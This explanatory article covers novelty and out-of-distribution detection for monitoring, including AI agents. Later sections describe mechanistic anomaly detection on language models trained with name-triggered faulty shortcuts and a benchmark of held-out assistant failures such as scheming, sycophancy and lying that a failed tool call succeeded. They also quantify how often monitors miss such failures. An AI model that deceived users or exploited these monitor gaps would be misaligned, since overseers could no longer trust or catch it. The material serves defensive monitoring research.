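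| Score | Invoice A | Invoice B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest stored invoice | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.5 | 18 |
| Gaussian density | 0.0084 | 0.0000098 |

### Setting the threshold from normal data

If normal invoices followed this Gaussian, a share exp(−D²/2) of them would be at least as far from the mean as an invoice at distance D. That share is 11% for A and 0.01% for B. A company that accepts a false-positive rate of 5% would flag invoices with D² above 5.99, which includes B but not A.

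Real data rarely fits a formula so well, so it is safer to count. The company sets aside some normal invoices, scores them against the rest, and puts the threshold where 95% of them pass. The invoices it sets aside must not also be in the record, because each would then find itself at distance zero. The same count gives every new item a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out items that score at least as high) / (1 + number of held-out items).

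If 3 of 999 held-out invoices score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.4%. Flagging everything with p ≤ 5% gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average, if new normal items come from the same source as the held-out ones. The rate can be higher for a particular held-out set, so *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) also derives an upper confidence bound on it at every threshold.

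Unnoticed thefts among the held-out items would distort the threshold. Suppose 1,000 held-out payments include 20 thefts, which have the highest scores. A threshold that flags 50 payments then flags only 30 normal ones, so the false-positive rate is 3.1% instead of 5%, but the higher threshold can also miss more future thefts. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect.

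None of these calculations gives the share of unexpected items the detector will catch. That share depends on where those items fall, and normal data contains no information about that.

### A score based on diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a newer score in February 2026. It measures how much a new item would increase the diversity of the record. One version of their diversity measure is

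diversity = N² / (sum of s² over all pairs of items, including each item with itself),

where N is the number of items and s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The result is roughly the number of different kinds of item.

If the record contains the embedding (1, 0) twice, its diversity is 4/4 = 1. Adding a third copy gives 9/9 = 1, so the copy has no novelty. Adding (0, 1) instead gives 9/5 = 1.8. Its novelty is the logarithm of the ratio of the new diversity to the old, log(1.8/1) = 0.59.

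The full method calculates this change for each class and gives more weight to classes to which the image classifier assigns a higher probability. In some settings it also subtracts a similar change for the whole training set. The score is fast to compute because the method keeps only the main direction of each class. An item's novelty for a given class then depends only on the angle between its embedding and that direction. The method worked about as well with 1% of the training pictures as with all of them.

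The threshold again comes from normal data, but the method has three other settings. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned these using images of random noise in place of new items, and acknowledge that the noise may not resemble the new items a detector receives in use.

### When new pictures have a higher density than familiar ones

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that low density can fail completely as a novelty score, even though it comes closest of these scores to the usual definition of an anomaly. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photos of house numbers. They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

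The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

| Training data | Test data | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Unseen pictures of animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | Unseen pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical picture of a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical held-out photo from the collection it was trained on. A detector that flagged low densities would have flagged the held-out photos rather than the house numbers.

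The same thing happened with two other kinds of density model, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. But a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the pixels of house numbers vary less, so the house numbers "sit inside" the other collection, as the researchers put it. Turning photos greyer raised their density, and pictures of a single flat colour scored highest.

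Items unlike anything in the training data can still have a higher probability density than normal items. Suppose that normal items consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squares add up to about 3,072, so nearly all normal items are about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where almost no item falls. Items from another source with a variance of 0.25 would be only about 28 from the centre, so they would have a higher density than normal items.

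One remedy is a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections, including one for image complexity. Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame errors in the estimated density, while others blame simple visual features that many image collections share and that outweigh what a picture shows.

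### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with no estimation error cannot guarantee that anomalies are detected, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the items.

They start from a principle. An invertible change of description loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not alter which items are anomalies. But it does alter their density. If z = f(x) is the new description of a one-dimensional item x, then

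density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|.

Where f stretches the scale, it spreads items out and lowers the density. Where f compresses the scale, the density rises.

Suppose a warehouse handles cube-shaped parcels with sides of up to one metre, and the side length x has density 2x, so small parcels are rare. The warehouse could equally well log the area of one face, x², or the volume, x³. The change-of-variables formula gives a density of 2x/2x = 1 for the area and 2x/3x² = 2/(3x) for the volume.

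| Description | Density for a 10 cm parcel | Density for a 90 cm parcel | Parcels in the lowest-density 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.2 | 1.8 | Sides under 22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | No way to choose |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 | Sides over 97 cm |

All three densities are exact, and anyone can calculate one measurement from another. But a detector that uses side length flags the smallest parcels, and one that uses volume flags the largest. A typicality test doesn't resolve this, because under face area every parcel is equally typical.

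Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of items, an invertible change of description exists under which the densities produce that ranking. Fixing the overall shape of the data doesn't solve the problem. Even if the new description has to follow a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions, for any two items, some change of description swaps their densities.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely design data to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras, image formats and processing steps all transform data in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind. These transformations could also reverse the ranking. They also constructed an image of mostly dark pixels with a few white ones. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but these were so similar to each other in colour that their density equalled that of the black pixels. A density score would flag only one dark shade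 of grey.

### The hidden assumption about new items

The other scores also depend on the description. If the company logged its invoices in euros instead of hundreds of euros, the nearest stored invoice would be 100.0 away from A and 100.1 away from B, so their nearest-neighbour scores would be almost the same. The Mahalanobis distance does not change with the units, because the covariance matrix changes with them, but it can change if the company logs the logarithm of the amount. Exact matching does not use distances, but its results depend on a similar choice of which details to compare.

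Choosing a description therefore amounts to a guess about where unexpected items will fall. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the connection precise. The best possible score is the ratio

density of unexpected items / density of normal items.

If unexpected items are spread evenly over the chosen description, the numerator is constant, and no method can do better than flagging low densities. Sun and colleagues use a similar assumption to justify the nearest-neighbour score.

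Suppose that unexpected parcels in the warehouse are spread evenly by volume. Their density by side length is then 3x², so the ratio is 3x²/2x = 1.5x, or 0.15 for the 10 cm parcel and 1.35 for the 90 cm one. Using volume instead gives the same results, 1/6.7 = 0.15 and 1/0.74 = 1.35, because a change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for this reason, but someone still has to specify how the unexpected items are distributed. The company might know, for instance, that inflated invoices usually have a high hourly rate.

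### Choosing a representation for the task

When nobody can describe the unexpected items in advance, it is more practical to choose a representation in which the relevant differences are large. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a modern density model on the pixels of CIFAR-10, and it again wrongly gave house numbers a higher density than the familiar photos. When they trained one on embeddings from a classifier trained to recognise the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, house numbers had a lower density than the familiar photos. The embeddings keep what distinguishes a horse from a truck and drop much of the brightness and texture that misled the pixel model.

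This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a detector needs prior knowledge, which here comes from the classifier's training. The encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, can therefore matter more than the formula for the score. Ding and colleagues tested three scores on microscope images, with healthy tissue as the normal data and tumours as the new items. All three scores had an AUROC of about 0.61 with an encoder trained on everyday photos, and 0.88 to 0.89 with one trained on tissue images.

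A density score can fail even when the representation is sensible. Järve and colleagues got good results with embeddings of CIFAR-10, but on a collection with 200 classes their density model had an AUROC of only 0.52 for similar-looking new pictures, while a single Gaussian on the same embeddings scored 0.71. They suspect their model was too small for so many classes. A more accurate density model may not help either, since Li and colleagues construct cases in which a less accurate one is the better detector.

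An encoder that detects one kind of change well may also miss another. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several encoders and in effect flags a picture if its score from any of them is unusual enough. Each encoder then needs a stricter threshold, because three independent checks that each flag 5% of normal pictures would together flag about 14%.

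Different fields in an agent's payment request need different representations. Changing one digit of the account number probably changes the request's embedding very little, so a nearest-neighbour or density score would barely distinguish a thief's account from the supplier's. An exact lookup is better for the account number, while a graded score is more useful for the invoice's description of the work.

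## How well do novelty scores perform in out-of-distribution benchmarks?

Researchers usually test novelty scores by mixing normal items with items from another source and measuring how well a score separates the two. These tests show whether the score can detect a change of source. Only a few recent tests measure whether it can also detect misbehaviour by an AI system.

### Building a benchmark

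*OpenOOD* (2022) evaluated 35 methods on the same set of tests. Each test uses a classifier trained on a normal set, such as CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes), and new pictures from other collections. Near sets show different kinds of object in a similar style, while far sets also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-100, the near sets are two other collections of everyday objects, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

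*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a set of photos in 1,000 classes. It also examined a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a detector should accept a familiar object in an unfamiliar style but flag a new kind of object. This setting is closer to monitoring in practice, where flagging a harmless change wastes somebody's time.

Out-of-distribution benchmarks contain a much larger share of new items than a monitor would see. The ImageNet test that Lee and Kang (2026) describe in *Dataset identity, not novelty* has 50,000 normal photos and 88,150 new pictures (54,878 near-out-of-distribution and 33,272 far-out-of-distribution), so nearly two thirds of the pictures are new. A company that monitors an agent might be looking for one call in 10,000.

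### Results for near and far shifts

The table gives recent AUROCs for four scores. Two of them, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance, appeared in the invoice example. The confidence score flags a picture if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Functional attribution measures how much the classifier's answer changes when its parameters are altered.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
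|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Functional attribution | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The Mahalanobis figures come from *RankOOD* (2025) and the others from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). Far shifts are usually easier to detect, but the confidence score did slightly worse on them for CIFAR-100. Every score reported for both collections did worse with 100 normal classes than with ten.

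Averages also hide large differences between sets in the same group. In *RankOOD*, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of the network had an AUROC of 0.982 on one far set, handwritten digits, and 0.423 on another, scenery, which is worse than guessing.

The near and far labels depend on judgement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured the distances between image collections using embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and sorted the collections into near, mid and far. Images of house numbers were mid relative to CIFAR-100 but far relative to TinyImageNet. The paper also found that the best detector depends on the type of network, how it was trained, and how severe the shift is, so a company can't simply pick the winner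 of a published ranking.

### From AUROC to alerts

An AUROC of 0.9 would be a good result in the table above. How many useful alerts it gives depends on the threshold. If the scores of normal and target items both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.9, d′ is 1.81. A threshold that lies z standard deviations above the normal centre then catches a share Φ(d′ − z) of the target items.

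Suppose that 5 of the company's 50,000 daily tool calls are harmful and, generously, that the detector separates harmful calls from normal ones as well as it separates two collections of images.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Harmful calls caught, AUROC 0.9 | Precision, AUROC 0.9 | Harmful calls caught, AUROC 0.99 | Precision, AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.8 | 0.11% | 4.8 | 0.19% |
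| 1% | 500 | 1.5 | 0.30% | 4.2 | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.9 | 5.5% |

With an AUROC of 0.9 and 50 false alerts a day, the company would catch one harmful call every two days and miss nine out of ten harmful calls. Even an AUROC of 0.99 would leave about 17 false alerts for each true one.

The bell-shaped score distributions are an assumption, and detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. Suppose one detector scores 80% of harmful calls higher than any normal call and scores the rest as if they were normal calls. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and it can catch 80% of harmful calls with no false alerts. Another detector scores every harmful call above exactly 90% of normal calls. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches no harmful calls at a false-positive rate of 5%. Before buying a detector, a company should ask for its recall at the false-positive rate the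 company can tolerate.

### Odd features and uncertain answers

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection to most of these methods. A user wants to know whether an item comes from a different source, but the usual scores measure whether the classifier's internal features for the item are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure which label to give it. A classifier can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what makes a dog different from both.

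In one demonstration, a small network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because telling them apart had never helped the network during training.

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to measure how common this problem is. They took the features that four ImageNet classifiers computed for normal and new pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because its developer doesn't know which new pictures will arrive. The oracle still made errors on held-out pictures from difficult collections. They regard these errors as irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle could draw only straight boundaries and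 a curved one might do better.

The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the shift. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions for each collection, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

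Confidence scores fail in other ways. A normal photo of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have several correct labels, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in each one. Confidence scores separated such photos from new ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, because the classifier was as confident about these as about normal photos. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence-type scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%, so they missed most of the new pictures.

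Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies:

- **An extra class for unknown things.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines or keyboards.
- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most benchmarks, but accuracy on familiar objects in changed styles fell by more than 10%.
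- **Measuring how uncertain the network is about its own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as the normal data grows, so detection gets worse with more data.
- **Larger models.** These helped, but the features of even the largest one, trained on internet-scale data, left an oracle error of over 5% on a difficult near set.

### Is there a case for the defence?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give some grounds for less pessimism, as they found that measurements of a trained classifier can predict which detectors will suit it. Their main measurement is how tightly the classifier packs the features of each class around a single point. Simple distance and boundary scores do better when the packing is tight. They trained a predictor on one type of network and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for another type, without any new images. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist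 and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere.

This shows that much of the inconsistency between benchmarks is predictable. It doesn't resolve the problem in the dog example, because if a network's features don't distinguish cats from dogs, no detector on the shortlist can either.

Another response is to change the question. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, ask whether a shift affects the model's task. If p is the density of normal data, q the density of the new data and f the model's output, their measure is

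S = −E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The first gradient points in the direction that changes the model's output fastest, and the second in the direction the data has shifted. If they are at right angles, their product is zero and the measure does not detect the shift. In a test with two inputs, prediction errors were largest when the data moved in the direction to which the model was most sensitive. The new measure rose and fell with these errors, while a density score stayed almost constant whichever way the data moved.

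That could prevent many pointless alerts, since a camera's new colour balance matters little if the classifier ignores colour. But it could also miss fraud. If a model approves payments without using the account number, a thief's account number would not affect its output, so the measure would ignore the most important sign of the theft.

Larger models also make it harder to say what is new. Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining on many classes for anyone who has to use a classifier for detection. But Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the boundary between familiar and new data is ill-defined for vision-language models, which learn from huge open-ended collections of pictures and text. Their benchmark instead tests how accurately ten such models recognise common objects that are inconspicuous or oddly shaped. Some recent detectors avoid this problem by guessing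 which new classes might turn up, so they depend on how good the guesses are. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, uses language models to propose names for these classes, and for data far from the training distribution it selects the candidate least like the normal classes.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Developers often use examples of new items to improve a detector. For example, a company might tune its novelty detector on last year's incidents. Lee and Kang measured how much of the improvement carries over to new items from another source.

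They compared two protocols. Take the ImageNet benchmark with its five new collections, and suppose that textures are the test case:

1. In the usual protocol, the detector learns from half of the normal validation photos and half of the textures. The test uses the other halves.
2. In the hold-out protocol, the detector learns from the same normal photos and from halves of the four other new collections. The test is identical, but the detector has never seen a texture picture.

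Each collection serves as the test case in turn. The AUROCs below are averages over the collections, for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant, on the test collection | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
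| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| A linear detector on all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

On ImageNet, the linear detector's AUROC falls from 0.9891 under the usual protocol to 0.9165 when the whole collection is held out. If the scores were normally distributed, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 82% to 36%. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowers its AUROC from 0.9451 to 0.7470, which is below that of the score that requires no fitting.

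The usual protocol resembles the one Li and colleagues used for their oracle. A high oracle score shows only that the features distinguish one particular collection from the normal photos. We can't expect a detector to reach that score when the source is unknown.

The drop depends on whether the detector can tell which normal class a picture resembles. For example, if many texture pictures happen to resemble honeycombs, a fitted detector can learn to flag anything near the "honeycomb" class. This works for more textures from the same collection but not for photos of wild animals. Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises individual pictures, does not explain the drop, because the usual protocol also tests on unseen pictures. Increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 with the same input raised the usual score but not the hold-out score.

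Lee and Kang tested this explanation by giving one detector a picture's distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another detector the same distances sorted by size. Sorting hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap between the two protocols was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 and 0.068.

They also derived a formula for the gap. Let Δ be the displacement from the centre of the normal data to the centre of the test collection, with length ‖Δ‖ in standard deviations. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other new collections. Then

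d′(usual) − d′(hold-out) = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ).

If ‖Δ‖ is 3, the AUROC is 0.98 under the usual protocol. For detectors with access to class identity, cos θ averaged about 0.42, so d′ would fall to 1.26 and the AUROC to 0.81. For detectors without it, cos θ averaged 0.91, so the AUROC would fall only to 0.97. The formula assumes a linear score and the same covariance for normal and new data, but its predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

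Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set is safe. One of the simple scores is the distance to the nearest class minus α times the variance of the distances to all classes. OpenOOD designates one new collection for validation, and researchers normally choose α on it before testing on the others. Under this procedure, the usual and hold-out AUROCs were almost identical (0.8940 and 0.8941 on ImageNet, 0.8074 and 0.8073 on CIFAR-100). But tuning also made little difference, as the AUROC with nothing fitted was only 0.003 lower on ImageNet and was 0.001 higher on CIFAR-100.

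### Novelty in text

Detectors can recognise a dataset in text, too. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a novelty problem. Its detector trains on about 40,000 safe chatbot prompts and no harmful text. It computes embeddings with three models and flags text that lies far from the safe examples.

Novelty scores achieve excellent headline results. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the AUROC was 0.994, and a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful items flagged only 2.0% of safe ones. However, the safe examples are instructions to a chatbot, so a detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions could do just as well. Such a detector would also flag inoffensive tweets.

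Results were much weaker on XSTest, whose harmful prompts resemble harmless ones. Two versions of the detector had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68. Ganguly and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, a collection in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. They treated the preferred responses as normal and the rejected ones as new. No method did much better than chance. They attribute this to the preferred responses already containing a lot of toxic text and often differing from the rejected ones by only a few words. This result would also be expected if the detector relied on differences between collections, because both sets of responses came from the same one.

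One of their tests suggests the opposite. The detector separated harmful requests rewritten as innocent study questions from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. But the disguised requests also came from a separate source, so the detector could have picked them out by a distinctive style.

The way the score is calculated also raises doubt, because part of it depends on how close a prompt is to the other prompts in the test batch. Many harmful prompts from one collection may form a tight cluster, which makes them easier to separate from the safe ones. A single harmful prompt among thousands of normal ones would not belong to such a cluster.

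*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how dataset identity affects a related task, recognising malicious prompts. The study trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in ordinary cross-validation than when an entire dataset was held out. Another classifier scored 96.6% at identifying which dataset a prompt came from. The malicious-prompt classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so they are not novelty detectors, but the result closely resembles the one for pictures.

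A change of dataset may not be a problem worth flagging. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested confidence scores on two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. At the threshold that 95% of normal examples pass, more than 95% of SNLI examples and 92% of QNLI examples also passed, so the scores almost entirely failed to detect novelty. But SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so a user might be happy for the model to answer its questions.

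### Unusual activity inside the model

A monitor can also look for novelty inside the model. In 2022 Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would record the internal activity behind a model's normal behaviour and flag outputs that seem to arise in a different way. A supervisor then wouldn't have to predict what the bad behaviour will look like or what triggers it.

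Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea for the research organisation EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four Alice-like names, then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with 24 other names. This test is fairer than many because its normal questions were also new to the detectors.

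The average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied greatly between tasks. These are averages across detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama's scores may be low in some cases because it hardly learned the faulty behaviour. This does not explain the sentiment task, where the researchers report that the faulty behaviour was strong but the detectors mostly missed it.

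One detector flags internal activity that has no prior record. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features, and counts the features that are active on a new question but never were on the trusted ones. Its AUROC for Llama was 0.998 on addition but only 0.737 on average. Across tasks and layers, its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis score, so counting these features added almost nothing to measuring distance.

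It is also unclear what the detectors responded to. The faulty shortcut sometimes gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree on some questions. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where they agree and 0.790 on questions where they disagree. The score was therefore no better at flagging prompts with Bob-like names when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the test with only two names, probably because the detectors could recognise the name itself.

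Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. Functional attribution is also a mechanistic anomaly detection method, but its image results on OpenOOD don't change this assessment, because that benchmark only tests whether a method can detect a change of dataset.

### Tests that target misbehaviour

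*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the best practical defence of novelty detection. Its benchmark, MOOD, is one of the few that test for misbehaviour by the AI system itself.

| Test | What the detector should flag | Is the target unexpected behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD* and Lee and Kang | Pictures from another collection | No |
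| Li and colleagues | New classes, or data from another collection | No |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Harmful text, usually from another collection | Mostly no |
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Malicious prompts | No, although they can cause it |
| Johnston and colleagues | Answers from a shortcut that the researchers trained into the model | Yes, in artificial form |
| Feng and colleagues | Deception, scheming and other failures by an assistant | Yes |

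Commercial safety classifiers have been trained on enormous collections of failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models, which are classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy, scheming and lying about tool calls. For example, tool calls always succeeded in the training data, but in the test a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model labelled the conversation safe, while a novelty detector flagged it because the error was unfamiliar.

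On average, the guard model caught 39% of the failures at a low false-positive rate. Adding two novelty scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text), raised this to 45%. This was a larger improvement than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. So novelty scores add something that a bigger classifier doesn't, but the combined system still misses more than half of the failures. The test also favours novelty detection, because all seven kinds of failure were new by design. Novelty scores would help less in detecting familiar kinds of misbehaviour.

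Feng and colleagues use a false-positive rate of 1% as an example when they explain how to set a threshold. At that rate, if a company had 50,000 conversations a day and 5 of them contained failures, the novelty scores would raise the average number of failures caught each day from 1.95 to 2.25. The company would still get about 500 false alerts a day. It would want a much lower false-positive rate, but the benchmark has only 2,160 normal safe conversations for setting the threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on about two of them.

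The false-positive rate could also be higher in use, because the conversations used to measure it resemble the training data, while real users bring new topics, languages and tools. To measure this effect, the benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which a novelty detector may well flag. Feng and colleagues reply that developers can prevent such alerts by adding harmless new material to the training data. That works for a new language, which needs to be added only once, but less well when users keep making new kinds of request. Somebody also has to decide each time that the new material is harmless.

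## What do alerts on first-seen events cost?

Computer security teams have years of practice at deciding whether new activity is harmless. Some of their tools raise first-seen alerts, which flag logged events that have no prior record, such as a login from a new country or a program's first run on a machine. Measurements from these teams give a fair idea of how many alerts to expect and what people do when there are too many.

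### New logins at Dropbox

An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop often wants data that the laptop can't reach, so they log in from it to other machines inside the company. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looked for such logins in 15 months of internal login records from the file-storage company Dropbox. The study first removed print jobs, automatic synchronisation and other logins that gave nobody meaningful access, which left about 3.5 million of the 784 million logins.

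An alert on every login along a path with no recent use would have fired over 24,000 times, or about 53 times a day. It would have flagged 0.7% of the remaining logins. If none of the removed logins would have raised an alert, the rate across all 784 million logins would be only 0.003%, but somebody would still have the same number of alerts to read.

The causes were ordinary. Engineers on call had to maintain machines they rarely touched, new employees had no history, and others had just returned from a long holiday or needed a service that people in their role seldom use. Dropbox's security tools and audits had found no attack of this kind, so nearly all of these alerts would have been false.

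Ho and colleagues' own detector, Hopper, looks for a change of credentials as well as a new destination. Suppose somebody logs in from Alice's laptop to a server as Alice, and then from that server to a payroll machine as Bob. If Alice has not used the payroll machine in the past 30 days, Hopper raises an alert. It does not raise an alert for an on-call engineer who logs in to an unfamiliar machine under her own name. When the logs don't show whether Alice or Bob started the second login, Hopper scores how rare the path is and reports only the most suspicious cases, with a limit of about five a day.

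The researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one attack by Dropbox's professional testers, and compared it with the best earlier detector, which relied on rarity.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 327 | False alarms in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 | 3,560 |
| Earlier detector, set to catch as many attacks | 309 | 27,927 |
| Earlier detector, set to raise as many false alarms | 156 | 3,556 |

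Hopper raises about 270 false alarms a month, roughly a sixth as many as the plain first-seen alert. This is partly because it ignores single logins by user accounts or from machines less than a week old, and logins that set up a machine for a new owner. These exemptions removed about 125,000 logins, but the first might also help an intruder with a brand-new account avoid detection.

The extra condition also helped Hopper catch attacks that involved no new path. In 82 of the simulations, the attacker used only paths that legitimate users had used before, and Hopper caught 75 of these attacks. A first-seen alert on paths would have had little or nothing to detect. The simulations rely on the researchers' assumptions about how attackers behave, so real attackers might evade Hopper more often.

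### When ordinary activity keeps changing

Other security tools examine nearly everything a computer does. They turn its system logs into a provenance graph, which links each process, file and network connection to the ones it came from. For example, the graph might link a browser to a file it downloaded, and that file to a program launched from it. The tools learn what normal graphs look like and flag parts that deviate.

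Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five such detectors on data from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. Researchers normally test detectors on recordings of staged attacks, in which the computers follow a simple routine. In one of these recordings, over 96% of processes had fewer than 20% of their log entries marked as unfamiliar. On a real machine, only about 65% of processes were below that level, and about a fifth had only unfamiliar entries.

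For one test, the researchers chose a machine on which unknown processes appeared every day. They trained the five detectors on a single day and ran them on the following week, which contained no attack. Three had false-positive rates above 23%, one stayed below 12%, and one stayed below 1%.

Orthrus had the lowest rate because it flagged very little. When attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a customer's server, it flagged only nine of about 31,700 malicious items. Nodlink, one of the three noisy detectors, caught 86% of the malicious processes it examined in that attack but raised nearly 40,000 false alarms.

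Xiao and colleagues sorted the false alarms on the changing machine by cause. The last column lists remedies based on each cause.

| Cause | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity: the record contains it, but rarely | A Windows process that runs over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information | Checking whether the activity has occurred at all, instead of how often |
| Unknown activity: the record doesn't contain it | A user who downloads many images during an online meeting | A longer record, if anybody has done it before |
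| Changed meaning: the details differ | A new file name, command option or internet address | A coarser match rule |

Sparse activity caused about half of the false alarms from two of the detectors, Magic and Flash. A strict no-prior-record flag would not have raised these alarms, which came from measuring rarity instead of absence. Changed details were the main problem for Nodlink. The one-day record probably made these problems worse, because it left out anything people do only once a week.

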